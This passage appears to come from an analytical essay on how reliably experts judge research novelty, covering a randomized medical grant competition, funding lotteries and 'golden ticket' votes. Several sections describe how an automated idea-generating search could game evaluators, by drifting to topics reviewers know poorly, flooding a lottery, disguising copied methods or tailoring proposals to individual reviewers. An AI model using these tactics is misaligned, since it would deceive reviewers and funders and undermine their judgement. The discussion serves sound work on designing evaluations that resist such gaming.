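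A search could exploit this tolerance by adding a few trivial new claims to a copied method. Liu and colleagues ran only a small pilot in which rejected proposals led to new ones, so we don't know how well ClaimNov would work against such a search. The main test also made the source easier to find by always including it among 20 or so papers, and finding the source was the hardest part for Gupta and Pruthi's detectors. An idea that somebody published within months was probably close to what the field was already doing, so we learn little from the test about ideas so unusual that nobody would have had them soon.

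Other checks have been compared with expert opinion instead. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), one such system matched experts' novelty labels for 81% of 32 ideas. Matching the experts is useful only if they can recognize new ideas.

### A grant competition with random evaluators

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a competition at a US medical school that drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists, some who had published on these diseases and some who hadn't, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The scientists scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on disease care, patients or research, giving 2,130 scores in total. They didn't know who had written a proposal or what other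 evaluators thought of it.

A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical publications. Twelve keywords form 66 pairs, so six new pairs would make the share 9%. They ranked the proposals by this share. To measure how close a proposal was to an evaluator's field, they compared its keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers.

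| Comparison | Difference in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator farthest from the topic, against the closest | +0.86 | 0.33 |
| Most novel proposal, against the least novel | −2.67 | 0.64 |

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests, since scores fell gradually with closeness instead of dropping sharply for direct competitors, and the pattern was similar for senior and junior evaluators.

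The choice of evaluators also changed the ranking. A ranking by the closest experts placed the average proposal about 32 positions away from its place in the ranking by all evaluators. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 positions on average.

This gives a search that learns from a fixed group of evaluators an easy way to raise its scores without improving its proposals. It can drift toward subjects the evaluators know little about, where they are more generous. Assigning specialists to every proposal would prevent this, but specialists may be the most attached to established methods.

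### Whether the novel proposals were worse

The novelty result is larger but much less certain, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Scores were highest for moderately novel proposals and fell mainly for the most novel fifth. Those proposals may have been worse in other ways, so Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, references, figures and the applicant's publication record.

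The estimate depends heavily on these adjustments. Without them, novelty and score had a correlation of only −0.03, which corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a point between the most and least novel proposals. The adjusted difference is ten times as large. The data needed for the adjustments were available for only 689 of the scores, or about 49 proposals' worth, and all scores of the same proposal share one novelty value. Some of the other adjusted estimates are odd. For example, each additional figure in a proposal appears to lower its score by 1.12 points, although proposals with more figures scored slightly higher before adjustment. The effect of closeness, unlike that of novelty, is about the same size with or without the adjustments.

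Novel proposals may deserve lower scores, even if the penalty is real. Boudreau and colleagues concede that novel work could have a lower expected value. They argue that its results should then also vary more, and that scores for novel proposals should have varied more too, but they didn't. However, evaluators gave one number for likely impact, so they could all agree that an idea would probably fail while knowing that it might succeed spectacularly. Testing whether the low scores were fair would require tracking the proposals' outcomes, including those of proposals that didn't win, which the study didn't do.

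A search should sometimes pursue ideas with low expected value. Suppose a conventional idea is certain to be worth 4, while a novel one has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. The novel idea is worth only 3 on average, so an evaluator who must choose one idea should prefer the conventional one. An evaluator who accurately scored 20 such novel ideas one at a time would therefore reject them all, but a search that carried out all 20 and kept the best would have an 88% chance of finding one worth 30.

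Later research mostly agrees that funders disadvantage unusual work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection penalizes high-risk research and that scientists with novel work got lower ratings in a Swiss program. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarizes a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

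Some experts do choose unusual proposals when they have the authority. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency where program directors choose the projects, the directors favored proposals that reviewers called creative or disagreed about. Wang notes that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. Wang also cites an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers whose scores varied more for riskier research, unlike the scores for novel proposals in the medical competition.

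These findings are compatible with the Stanford studies, in which reviewers overrated the novelty of a model's ideas. Experts may like ideas that seem fresh but are easy to understand, and dislike ones that depart too far from what they know. The two kinds of study also measure novelty differently. A proposal that combines methods from several papers would count as heavily borrowed in Gupta and Pruthi's study, but could score as highly novel on the keyword measure if nobody had combined those topics before. A search rewarded for new keyword pairs would quickly start combining unrelated topics.

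### Drawing lots above a threshold

If experts can tell bad proposals from acceptable ones but can't reliably rank the acceptable ones, a funder can use review just to screen out the bad proposals, then choose among the rest by lottery. Wang summarizes an analysis of Australian grants that supports the premise. Of 620 funded proposals, 59% would sometimes have failed with different reviewers, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications succeeded with every set of reviewers.

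New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applications in 2013. The British Academy has been trialing the same approach for its small grants since 2022 and extended the trial to another program in 2024. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, the academy wanted to reduce the work of assessing applications and the influence of unconscious bias. Austria's science fund uses a lottery specifically for high-risk ideas. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, the fund removes applicants' names, screens proposals for plausibility, has an international jury choose the fundable ones, and draws some of the winners at random. It also tells applicants in advance that failure is acceptable.

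A lottery makes it possible to compare winners and losers of similar quality. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in New Zealand, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Its results were inconclusive, according to the Health Economics Research Centre. The study tested whether winning a grant makes researchers more productive, so it doesn't show whether a lottery selects more novel work than a ranking does. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for research organizations, says the effects of lotteries are still largely unknown.

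Suppose a funder can support 10% of proposals, scores are normally distributed, and a few unusual proposals score on average one standard deviation above or below the rest. The table gives their chances of funding in each case.

| Average score | Fund the top 10% | Draw from the top half | Draw from the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Same as most proposals | 10% | 10% | 10% |
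| One standard deviation higher | 39% | 17% | 12% |

If reviewers undervalue novel proposals by one standard deviation, funding by lottery from the top-scoring half nearly triples those proposals' chances compared with a strict ranking. Their chances remain far below average because most still score too low to enter the draw. The lottery also gives some protection against exploitation, since a proposal that gains one standard deviation through appeal alone has a 17% chance of funding, down from 39% under a strict ranking. But the lottery reduces the influence of the score whatever the score reflects, so it also hurts proposals that score higher because they are better, and helps those that score lower because they are worse, by the same amounts.

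A search could defeat this protection by submitting many proposals. Suppose 100 proposals by people clear the threshold and compete for ten grants. If a program submits another 400 that also clear it, the program will win about eight of the ten, even if none of its proposals is better than the average human one. People respond to better odds too. After one British scheme switched to a lottery, about 500 more people applied each year. Funders could limit entries per applicant, but to restrain a search they would need to limit entries per idea, which requires someone to recognize the same idea in different words.

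Gupta and Pruthi's results also suggest that a disguised copy would often pass a threshold based on ordinary review. It would then have the same chance in the draw as any original proposal. A funder could search for sources after the draw, when only the winners need checking. At an hour each, ten winners would take ten hours, and the funder could replace any copied proposal with the next one drawn.

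### One reviewer's golden ticket

Another remedy lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program one such vote per round since 2017. The US National Science Foundation calls this a golden ticket and has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. In the published study of the Danish program, researchers asked grant holders how they saw risk but didn't compare the chosen projects with those another rule would have funded.

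Wang simulated the comparison with 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2024. Each paper had scores from several reviewers. Suppose one paper got 8, 4 and 4, and another got 6, 6 and 5. The second has the higher average, but the first has a champion. Wang measured a champion's support by the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, each rule would have picked papers whose later citations differed from those of a random draw as follows:

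| Papers chosen by | Citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Greatest disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone champion | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Once the average score was known, a lone reviewer's support added no detectable information. Selecting papers by their highest single score did better than a lottery, but mainly because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too. Among 698 pairs of papers with the same average, those with at least one reviewer in favor of acceptance ended up only 0.17 percentile points higher than those without.

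This is evidence against assuming that a lone enthusiast knows better, but it isn't a test of real golden tickets. A reviewer who can save only one proposal has to choose carefully and may have reasons that the score doesn't reflect. Wang also compared average citations, whereas funders use golden tickets in the hope of finding rare breakthroughs. The example of the 20 novel ideas shows that a rule can do badly on average and still find the best result. The reviewers were judging finished papers, and Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of them.

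The limit of one ticket per reviewer matters most for preventing exploitation. In Wang's data, 62% of rejected papers had at least one reviewer whose score was high enough for acceptance. If one such reviewer were always enough to save a paper, most rejections would be reversed. With one ticket each, ten reviewers can let through at most ten bad proposals, however many a search produces.

But the search can still select which ten. A reviewer with one ticket will use it on a personal favorite, and the more proposals a search submits, the more likely one is to appeal to that reviewer's weaknesses. If the program learns which proposals received tickets, it can tailor the next batch to the same reviewers. Using new reviewers each round would make this harder, as with a held-out panel, and so would hiding whether a winner got in through a ticket or the panel's average.

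The champion is also likely to be worse than other reviewers at spotting a copy. Evaluators in the medical competition gave higher scores to work outside their field, so a lone enthusiast may often be the reviewer who knows the relevant literature least. A colleague may give a low score because the method is familiar. Champions should therefore be able to use a ticket to overrule doubts about whether an idea will work, but not to overrule a colleague who can name the paper it came from.
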